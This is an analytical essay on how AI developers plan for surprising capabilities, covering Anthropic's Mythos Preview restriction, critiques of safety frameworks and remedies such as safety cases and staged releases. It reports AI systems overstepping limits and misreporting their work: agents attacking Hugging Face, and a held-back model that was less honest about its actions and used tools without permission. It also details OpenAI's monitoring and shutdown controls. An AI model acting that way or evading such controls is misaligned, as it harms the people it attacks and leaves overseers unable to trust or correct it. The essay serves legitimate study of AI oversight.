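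Partners in the project were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noted that the model raised few false alarms. Because the model is good at writing exploits, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of time. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at writing exploits, and that its progress in finding flaws was probably mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

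This difference affects which row of a risk plan needs the new target. Companies already had to assume that AI could find their flaws. From April, someone would need much less skill to exploit them. Engineers at Anthropic without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

### A restriction that the policy did not require

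In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic assessed the model under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also decided that the model was too capable to release to the public, and explained in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's four thresholds alone gave no reason to withhold the model.

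At least one of Anthropic's plans did cover cyber risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers "cyber offense" and has a tiered system for evaluating models against each category of risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) also reported that the plan covered cyberattacks.

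Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet its legal duties and the Responsible Scaling Policy to set out what it regards as best practice. This explains how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, could state in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The paper came out in the same month as version 3.0 of the policy.

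Anthropic had listed the danger in its compliance framework but not in its better-known policy, so the capability was only partly unlisted. The listing does not show that Anthropic had planned a response, because the company attributes its restriction on access to what its testers found. It limited access first and developed public safeguards afterwards.

Under the restriction, partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitored for three kinds of use: prohibited work such as building computer worms, dual-use work with a high risk of harm, and routine work with some potential for harm. The classifiers did not block anything, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to work freely. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual-use work in later public models.

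The monitoring used methods similar to those of the Constitutional Classifiers, so some of the work on guarding against biological weapons proved useful against a danger for which the policy had no threshold. That work probably shortened *L*, the time needed to build safeguards, in the buffer sum. About two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with protections.

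The later arrangements look even more like the 2024 design for biology. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes public models that block most cyber work and three levels of access for qualified security professionals. The company is still trying to make its filters stop fewer harmless programming requests. It has built filters and exemptions for trusted users in both biology and cybersecurity, but it published the design in advance only for biology.

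Version 3.4 of the policy has the same four areas of risk as version 3.0. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes to the policy, but none for cyber operations. Yet in June, Anthropic (2026) had included offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that it wanted the law to cover. The company is therefore unlikely to have left cyber operations out of the policy because it considers the risk low.

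Intrusion has affected the policy's other rows, though. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), in August Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low". It cited security incidents involving its models, including cyberattacks that three of them carried out during internal tests. A model's skill at intrusion matters both when people misuse it and when the model acts without permission, but the policy has a threshold only for the second.

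### Why the two cases differed

| | Biological weapons | Computer intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the safety policy | Formal threshold | Under assessment, then removed |
| Published design for safeguards | Seven months before activation | None in the safety policy |
| Speed of the change | Gradual loss of confidence that the risk was low | About seven months ahead of trend |
| Reason for acting | Anthropic could not rule the ability out | Tests demonstrated the ability |
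| First response | Public release with new safeguards | Release to selected partners only |

Listing capabilities seems to have mattered most in biology, where the evidence never became clear. Without a written threshold, the company would have had little reason to act, because filters cost money and annoy customers, and nobody could point to a novice who had built a weapon with Claude's help. The policy required those who thought the model was safe to show it, and in May 2025 they no longer could.

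Computer intrusion gives much clearer evidence. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and 181 working exploits are hard to dispute. Anthropic's leaders could see the danger without a predefined threshold. This suggests that discretion is a better substitute for a plan when a capability is easy to demonstrate, and a poor one when the company would have to act while still in doubt.

The difference in lead time between the cases matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic did not have to finish new safeguards before announcing Mythos Preview. The announcement came six weeks after the model's first internal use, whereas seven months passed between design and activation in the biology case. Restricting access takes little engineering, so Anthropic could respond almost at once and do the slower work later, though it lost the revenue from a general release in the meantime.

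The size of the leap mattered less than one might expect because the company chose to restrict the model's release, though no rule required it to. The restriction gave no protection inside the company. Staff were already using the model in the month before the announcement, when much of the testing that Carlini and colleagues describe took place. With a larger leap, staff would have been using a more dangerous model before anyone had measured it.

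The restriction in the second case therefore depended mostly on the company's discretion, which has weaknesses that a written rule can avoid. Another company with the same policy could have released the model without breaking any of its thresholds. Discretion also left unclear when the restriction would end. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Project Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By then, public models from the same family had been available with safeguards for months. The company may have been right that the safeguards were enough, but it had not said in advance what "sufficient" would mean.

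A formal threshold might have forced it to, but a cyber row in version 3.0 would not necessarily have led to a better outcome. Anthropic might have set the threshold too high, or based it on Cybench, which Mythos Preview then made useless. It might also have planned for a gradual rise in capabilities and had only half-built filters in April. The restriction would then still have been the best option.

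These two cases cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in the kind of danger, the year, the version of the policy and the type of evidence. Both also come from Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk more than most and whose staff supplied most of the facts. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can be good publicity as well as good practice. AISI and Epoch AI provide some independent support for the size of the leap, but there is no such check on how Anthropic reached its decision. If another developer saw a similar leap and released its model quietly, the public might never learn of that case and be able to compare it with this one.

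One company's restraint also delays the spread of a capability for only a limited time. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's next models did not repeat Mythos Preview's leap. METR found in June that Claude Mythos 5 was consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and in August Anthropic described a stronger internal model as a noticeable improvement but a smaller step than Mythos Preview.

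The company was still short of protections at the end of the year. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company delayed the release of its latest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company therefore keeps the same discretion it had in April.

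## Do the critics of static checklists show that the planning logic is at fault?

Anthropic's planning worked best against a danger that it had listed early. Critics of frontier safety frameworks argue that such lists leave out important dangers, that companies can satisfy a list without becoming safer, and that companies loosen their commitments when keeping them gets expensive. These complaints call for different responses, because omissions may be a limit of gap analysis itself, but a company that loosens its commitments may be at fault whatever planning method it uses.

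### Dangers missing from the list

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, published one of the sharpest critiques, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In it, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, writing for themselves rather than for the institute as a whole, review documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compare a developer to someone walking through a minefield, who must avoid the mines a detector can find, improve the detector, and allow for mines it can't find yet. They say most of the frameworks attempt the first task, some contribute to the second, and hardly any deal with the third.

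One of their examples comes from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. In it, the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. The policy also required a compelling case that Anthropic was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that these positions conflict. Anthropic's lack of understanding did not justify leaving persuasion out, though evidence of low risk would have.

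They want developers to estimate total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has identified. Suppose a developer lists five dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and dangers missing from the list add another 1%. The total is about 1.5%. The developer then closes every gap in its plan and cuts each listed risk by 80%. Its gap analysis now shows no work left, but the total risk has fallen only to about 1.1%.

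Nobody knows the real figure for the 1% in this example. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering puts a number on uncertainty even if the number is a guess, and that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure along with the levels that would make it stop. But NASA's engineers know what a rocket is made of. Experts were wrong by about five years about when a model would match top virologists. They could name that capability in advance, so their guesses about capabilities they can't name deserve little trust. A rough figure would still be a useful reminder that closing every listed gap doesn't bring the risk to zero. Collman and colleagues expect an honest figure to show that building more capable models is reckless, but a reader who disagrees can still accept their point about lists.

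*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) helps explain why the lists are incomplete. Risk management normally begins with a system's purpose, its boundaries, its likely users and the conditions in which it will operate. The maker of an insulin pump can use these to list most of what might go wrong. A general-purpose model has no such boundaries, and most of the AI standards now in use date from before such models existed. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a topic may have few open problems on their list because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. A risk plan may likewise list few gaps because the planners did not search thoroughly.

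NIST tells organisations to refine the target in every round, which answers the charge that its profiles are static. This helps with dangers that someone has noticed since the last round. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry has a procedure for this, in which investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn "unknown" risks into "known" ones, which managers must then either reduce or formally accept. An AI developer could do the same after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, but learning this way depends on people being able to recover from the first accident.

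The omission problem is therefore inherent in gap analysis, which can compare only the rows somebody has written. Regular revision reduces the problem only if somebody searches for new dangers between rounds.

### What twelve frameworks contain

Few companies have promised to do that search. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, published scores for 12 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

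Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 has made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
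| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The companies have put much more thought into handling the risks they list than into deciding which risks to list. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But all 12 scored 10% or less on having a process to find new kinds of risk before release, so a company could not fill that gap by copying its competitors.

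Meta was a partial exception. It scored 50% on its process for spotting new dangers after release and 75% on feeding its findings back into its assessments. However, the process starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, which may be too late.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and the researchers acknowledge that this may reveal little about practice. A careful company with a vague document scores badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, because it measures a young industry against others that have had decades to learn. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced.

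The scoring also shares a limit with checklists in general, because the researchers recorded whether a commitment was present but could not judge its quality. A company could therefore set its thresholds too high to catch anything and still get full marks for having them.

### When the paperwork becomes the goal

Safety engineers know this problem well. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official Nimrod Review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009.

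The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but the customer accepted the work. The safety case listed the risk of fire in the part of the aircraft where the fire began, but rated it improbable. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

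Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes a similar argument about AI, that experience with earlier models suggests severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable evidence, and the company offers it alongside other arguments, including experiments with deliberately adversarial training. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The Nimrod's managers made no such allowance. But a record of safe operation is weaker evidence for a new model than for an aircraft, because each new model is in effect a new design.

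The Nimrod case transfers less well to AI in another respect. The aircraft's design had been fixed for years, the physics of burning fuel was well understood, and Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. An equally careful safety case for an AI model might still miss the danger, because tests can't establish the upper limit of what the model can do.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies' procedures can become formalities. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its required tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, so a completed test meant less than it appeared to. Karnofsky warns that when a required safeguard seems unreasonable to the staff who must build it, they may try to satisfy its wording without achieving its purpose. But no one has yet traced a disaster to a paper exercise at an AI company, so the comparison with the Nimrod is a warning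 about what could happen.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more practical, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep people's attention on the danger. The same reasoning applies to gap analysis. NIST defines a profile by the outcomes an organisation achieves, so a team that counts finished documents is using the method badly. The mistake is easy to make because a manager can raise a score for paperwork much faster than a score for safety. This criticism is about how people use the method and what their organisations reward.

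### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

A company can also close a gap by lowering the target. SaferAI's researchers found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them.

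The most important example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language, which most readers had taken to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

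The old promise had always had an exception, which in the first version applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version broadened it so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Collman and colleagues had also noticed that a later version dropped the 2023 policy's commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause.

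Anthropic explained the rewrite by comparing its hopes in 2023 with what had happened since. It had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, which it did, and that other companies would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required such documents.

The plan for the higher thresholds failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one, people would be alarmed enough for governments and competitors to act together. Instead, the tests gave ambiguous results, which were weak grounds for asking anyone else to act, and US politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company was also approaching levels at which its own policy would require protections that it did not think one firm could build. It considered defining those protections so loosely that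 it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Some of this trouble came from poor planning. Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later. NIST's version of gap analysis includes an estimate of the staff and money needed to close each gap. Nobody could make that estimate for undefined safeguards, so Anthropic had promised to close gaps without knowing how large they were.

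### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 splits the old policy in two. One part contains the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and the stricter security standards now appear only there. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if others didn't match it, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

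Two regular documents accompany the policy. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The Risk Reports assess the overall danger from the company's models and must address any gaps between its current measures and its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's rewritten policy therefore still uses gap analysis. The company describes a desired state, compares it with the present one and reports the difference. The old policy implied that development would stop if the gap, *G*, was above zero and the company could not close it in time. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes *G* and then decides what to do.

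The policy also changes. Anthropic issued five versions in the 29 months from September 2023 to February 2026, and by 8 July it had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new dangers, but it also makes it easier to back away from commitments. SaferAI's researchers point out that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptations from weakened commitments without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic now keeps such a record for its roadmap, including an archive of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed.

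### Honesty about limits and the cost of a broken promise

Karnofsky thinks the change will get more safety work done. In his experience, a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The goal of protecting against jailbreaks was both, and people across the company worked on it urgently. The next level seemed so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

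One early result supports him. Anthropic met its roadmap goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months before the deadline, but the company chose the goal, set the date and judged the result. An achievable target may also fall well short of what safety requires, and the old policy at least based its targets on the danger. The industry recommendations still set targets that way, but Anthropic has not promised to meet them on its own.

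GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and fallen behind less careful developers. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, explain why, and publish more about the danger. The reviewers preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

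They also pointed out that Anthropic gave up a costly, and therefore believable, way to signal danger, which was to pause. A report that admits to high risk while the company carries on will not have the same effect. Other developers may weaken their own promises and leave out the new reports. Independent reviewers have to examine a report only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work.

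In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the change early, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says people should still hold the company accountable for making the promise.

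This criticism is mostly about incentives. Under the old plan, Anthropic correctly identified a gap between the security it had and the security it thought it would need. The company did not want to accept the disadvantage of stopping while its competitors continued, and a better comparison of its current and target security would not have changed that.

### The same rule for everyone

Later events support this reading. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, saying he wants the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI,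 made a similar proposal within hours. Amodei's proposal is the conditional rule that Anthropic had stopped promising to follow alone, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

The same day, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next model's pre-training, mainly to improve alignment and the security of model weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. The company has also paused model launches, and plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

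In February, Karnofsky did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on the basis of a policy like this one. Anthropic has now slowed down somewhat, but by choice. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Whether six weeks counts is debatable. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

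In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A law with capability thresholds would give at least the companies it covered less competitive reason to loosen them. But regulators would have to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic found that the tests often could not settle this.

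## Which changes help a plan cope with surprise?

A law with capability thresholds would still depend on tests and on someone having named the right danger. Five changes could make gap analysis rely less on both. Developers already use parts of most of them, and lawmakers have begun to require a few. All five have drawbacks, and only one involves searching for capabilities that nobody has listed.

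### Open-ended search and paired indicators

SaferAI's scores showed that AI companies commit to very little searching for new dangers before release. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, had already proposed a remedy in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. A developer would start from published catalogues of AI risks and drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Under that rule, a developer could not leave out persuasion merely because it didn't yet understand that risk.

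The developer would then run open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a system for faults as an attacker might. Testers often work through set categories of harm, but here they could look for anything. Some would come from outside the company, and the developer would promise not to suppress their findings. If any tester found something serious, staff would write out step by step how it could lead to harm and revise the plan.

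Campos and colleagues give the example of models becoming able to read more text at once. Planners had assumed that a model adds to biological risk through what it learned in training. Once users can paste in whole documents, they can supply knowledge the model lacks. Planners had already listed biology as a risk, but not this route to it, and a test without documents would understate the danger.

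The search's success depends on who the testers are. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of noticing a particular unlisted danger. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 testers will notice it. If they all have the same background, and none knows how fraudsters win the trust of lonely people, the chance may be close to zero. A report of "nothing found" would look the same to the company in either case. The search also takes up scarce experts' time, gives outsiders early access to a model and can delay its release, and it has no obvious stopping point.

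The same framework links each measured level of risk to a required level of protection. It measures risk with key risk indicators, such as a test score, and protection with key control indicators, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that fail. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, the set of computer-intrusion problems, must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

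A simplified calculation shows how the pairs work. Let *u* be the yearly chance of harm without safeguards and *r* the chance that the developer will tolerate. The safeguards must then remove a share *k* of the risk:

*k* = 1 − *r* / *u*.

If a developer accepts a risk of at most 1% and the risk without safeguards is 5%, the safeguards must remove 80% of it. If a better model raises the risk without safeguards to 20%, they must remove 95%. The old safeguards would leave a risk of 4%, four times the developer's limit. These calculations set the required safeguards (*T* in the notation used for frontier safety frameworks) for several levels of capability (*c*) before any model reaches them.

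This helps when a capability arrives early because the company doesn't have to start by arguing about what the new model needs. It still has to build the safeguards, and Campos and colleagues would pause development until it did. For changes after testing, they also suggest watching outside indicators, such as the use of language models in cybercrime and improvements in scaffolds.

Getting the numbers right is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. These experts would have to predict how a score affects crime, while the experts who misjudged the virology test by about five years only had to predict a score. Campos and colleagues accept that such links are still difficult to establish. An indicator also becomes less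 informative once models reach its maximum score. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench problem Anthropic gave it, so a developer using the fictional pair would have known that its model was past 60% but not how far past the danger level it was.

### Safety cases with conditions for reopening them

In the worked example of a gap analysis, the team chose a target score of 3 for computer intrusion without recording what it believed about the model's ability. The team could record that belief in a safety case, along with the evidence for it and the events that would cast doubt on it.

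Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

Suppose a developer claims that its model would not let an unskilled person break into a well-defended company. Its safety case might contain these lines:

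| What the claim relies on | Evidence to monitor | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't complete the attack on its own | Tests with the best scaffold available and a large token budget | One complete success, or a scaffold that clearly raises the average number of steps completed |
| The filter stops most harmful requests | Staged jailbreak attempts each week | More than 5% of attempts succeed |
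| Users can't get around account checks | Investigations of suspended accounts | One confirmed case of an attacker returning under a new name |

This safety case is well suited to changes made after testing. If a customer gave a tested model a better software scaffold, the gap table in the worked example would stay the same, but under the safety case the new scaffold would be grounds for a new test, provided that someone at the company heard about it.

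A safety case helps less when a listed capability arrives early. The developer learns which part of its argument has failed, which saves some time, but it still has no safeguards to replace that part. An unlisted capability may not affect the argument. The developer could make a broader claim, such as that the model will not contribute to any catastrophe, but would then struggle to say what evidence to monitor.

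Anthropic has moved towards arguments of this kind and away from fixed lists. It writes in its current policy that specifying controls in advance for future models proved "overly rigid". For the industry, it instead recommends that a developer make a strong argument that, for example, its products will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would like third parties to judge these arguments, but until they do, each developer judges its own.

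Updating the cases also takes staff time, and the developer has to choose how sensitive to make the conditions for reopening them. If the conditions are too loose, some changes that should reopen a case won't. Tight conditions will keep a case open almost constantly if the developer changes its models every few weeks, and tired reviewers may start approving it as a formality. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was treated as a formality, and it missed serious fire hazards before a fatal crash in 2006.

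### Staged access, incident response and held releases

Some safeguards work even when nobody predicted the danger. A developer can give a model to a small group first, prepare to shut it down quickly if something goes wrong, or decide not to release it.

OpenAI used staged access for GPT-6 Astra, a model for which it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded in August by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, in September, and that paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted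 testers.

Computer intrusion was on OpenAI's list, so this example doesn't show staged access catching an unlisted danger. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview comes closer to showing that, because Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold. In principle, a small release can also expose problems that nobody thought to test for while they can harm only a few people, but only if it gets enough use. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations. At 10,000 a day, that takes a month. A stage that lasts a few days will reveal only more common problems, and only if someone reviews the conversations.

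Incident response also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company did not know for a week. Even a good containment plan would not have helped during that week.

OpenAI then rebuilt much of its monitoring, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to stronger automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

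At worst, then, the agents would have about an hour after detection, compared with a week in July. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises further measures that OpenAI described in November. The company trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

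These measures apply to what a model does, so they can catch an ability that the plan doesn't list. A model that found a new way into a company's servers would still be accessing them without authorisation. The measures are much weaker against harm that looks like ordinary use. For example, a detector built for data theft might not flag a polite conversation in which a very persuasive model talks someone into handing over money.

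The computing and time these changes take are unusually well documented. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, so a fixed supply of computing can support about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2). The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

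Holding back a release is the bluntest of the three measures. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, says the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model also failed to check back for further directions.

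The concern was the model's behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability, so a plan that listed only capability thresholds might have shown no gap, as with emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. OpenAI could act because it also tested for deception and for exceeding instructions, and was willing to give up a product over the results. It did not need a forecast or a capability threshold to hold the model back. A fault that none of the tests covered would have been released with the model.

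A held release costs the company revenue and makes customers impatient. It also leaves the underlying problem for the next model, which OpenAI expected to be even more capable. Like any check at release, the hold didn't protect staff who were already using the model. Staged access and incident response hardly work for models with public weights, because the developer can't recall the weights.

### Reviews on a schedule and between scheduled dates

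Regular reviews catch slow changes that nobody reports, and out-of-cycle reviews respond to events. Anthropic's policy now includes both through its Risk Reports and its separate analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models.

The schedule leaves a longer interval than it seems to. A model that Anthropic deploys just after a report's 30-day cut-off may have to wait about seven months for its first report, one month until the current report appears and six more until the next. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of intrusion task that the best models can complete nearly triples in seven months:

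2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

The out-of-cycle analyses should mean that the models that matter most are analyzed sooner. For internal use, Anthropic counts a model as significantly riskier at least whenever it deploys the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or riskier. For a public model, only its release triggers an out-of-cycle analysis, so a new scaffold that made an old public model more dangerous would not require one before the next report.

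Reviews can also cover past decisions. In its reports, Anthropic must consider whether its decisions to deploy models internally between reports still look reasonable given what it has since learned. It must also disclose missed safety goals and notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether the results were good.

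A review lets a company add unlisted capabilities to its plan but doesn't ensure that it will. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The current version requires the company's reports to explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. Yet Anthropic revised the policy three times in the three months after announcing Mythos Preview without adding a cyber threshold. Reviewers have to be willing to add a capability, and adding one creates work and obligations for the company that employs them.

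OpenAI's main response to the summer's events was an out-of-cycle review. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. This was a sensible reaction, but it came after both the attack and the evidence about Astra, and a company that revises its plan only after incidents will always have one suited to the previous incident.

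More frequent reviews have a drawback too, because staff start to rush, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months. A rushed review may miss the small oddities that would have revealed a surprise.

### Planning for assumptions to fail

Military planners and water engineers have worked for decades on how to make plans cope with surprise. Researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the army's expectations about its future enemy were becoming outdated. The planner lists the assumptions in an existing plan that would force a major change if they proved wrong. The planner then gives each assumption a signpost, an observable sign that it is failing. The planner also chooses shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail.

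Dynamic adaptive policy pathways add a sequence of measures. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the method in 2013, mainly for Dutch water management. Each measure has a tipping point, the condition at which it stops being good enough. For example, a dike might be adequate for up to half a metre of sea-level rise. Planners need to monitor the sea level, know which measure comes next, and start building it early enough, but they don't need to know the year in which the sea will rise that far.

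An AI developer could plan for computer intrusion in the same way. Suppose its best model can complete intrusions that would take a skilled person 5 hours, and the company can offer its models in three ways. All the figures are invented except the rates of progress below.

| Who can use the model for security work | Good enough until a model can complete intrusions of | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
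| Anyone, with filters | 20 hours | Already running |
| Security professionals whose identity the company has checked | 80 hours | 6 months |
| A few partner organisations | 320 hours | 2 weeks |

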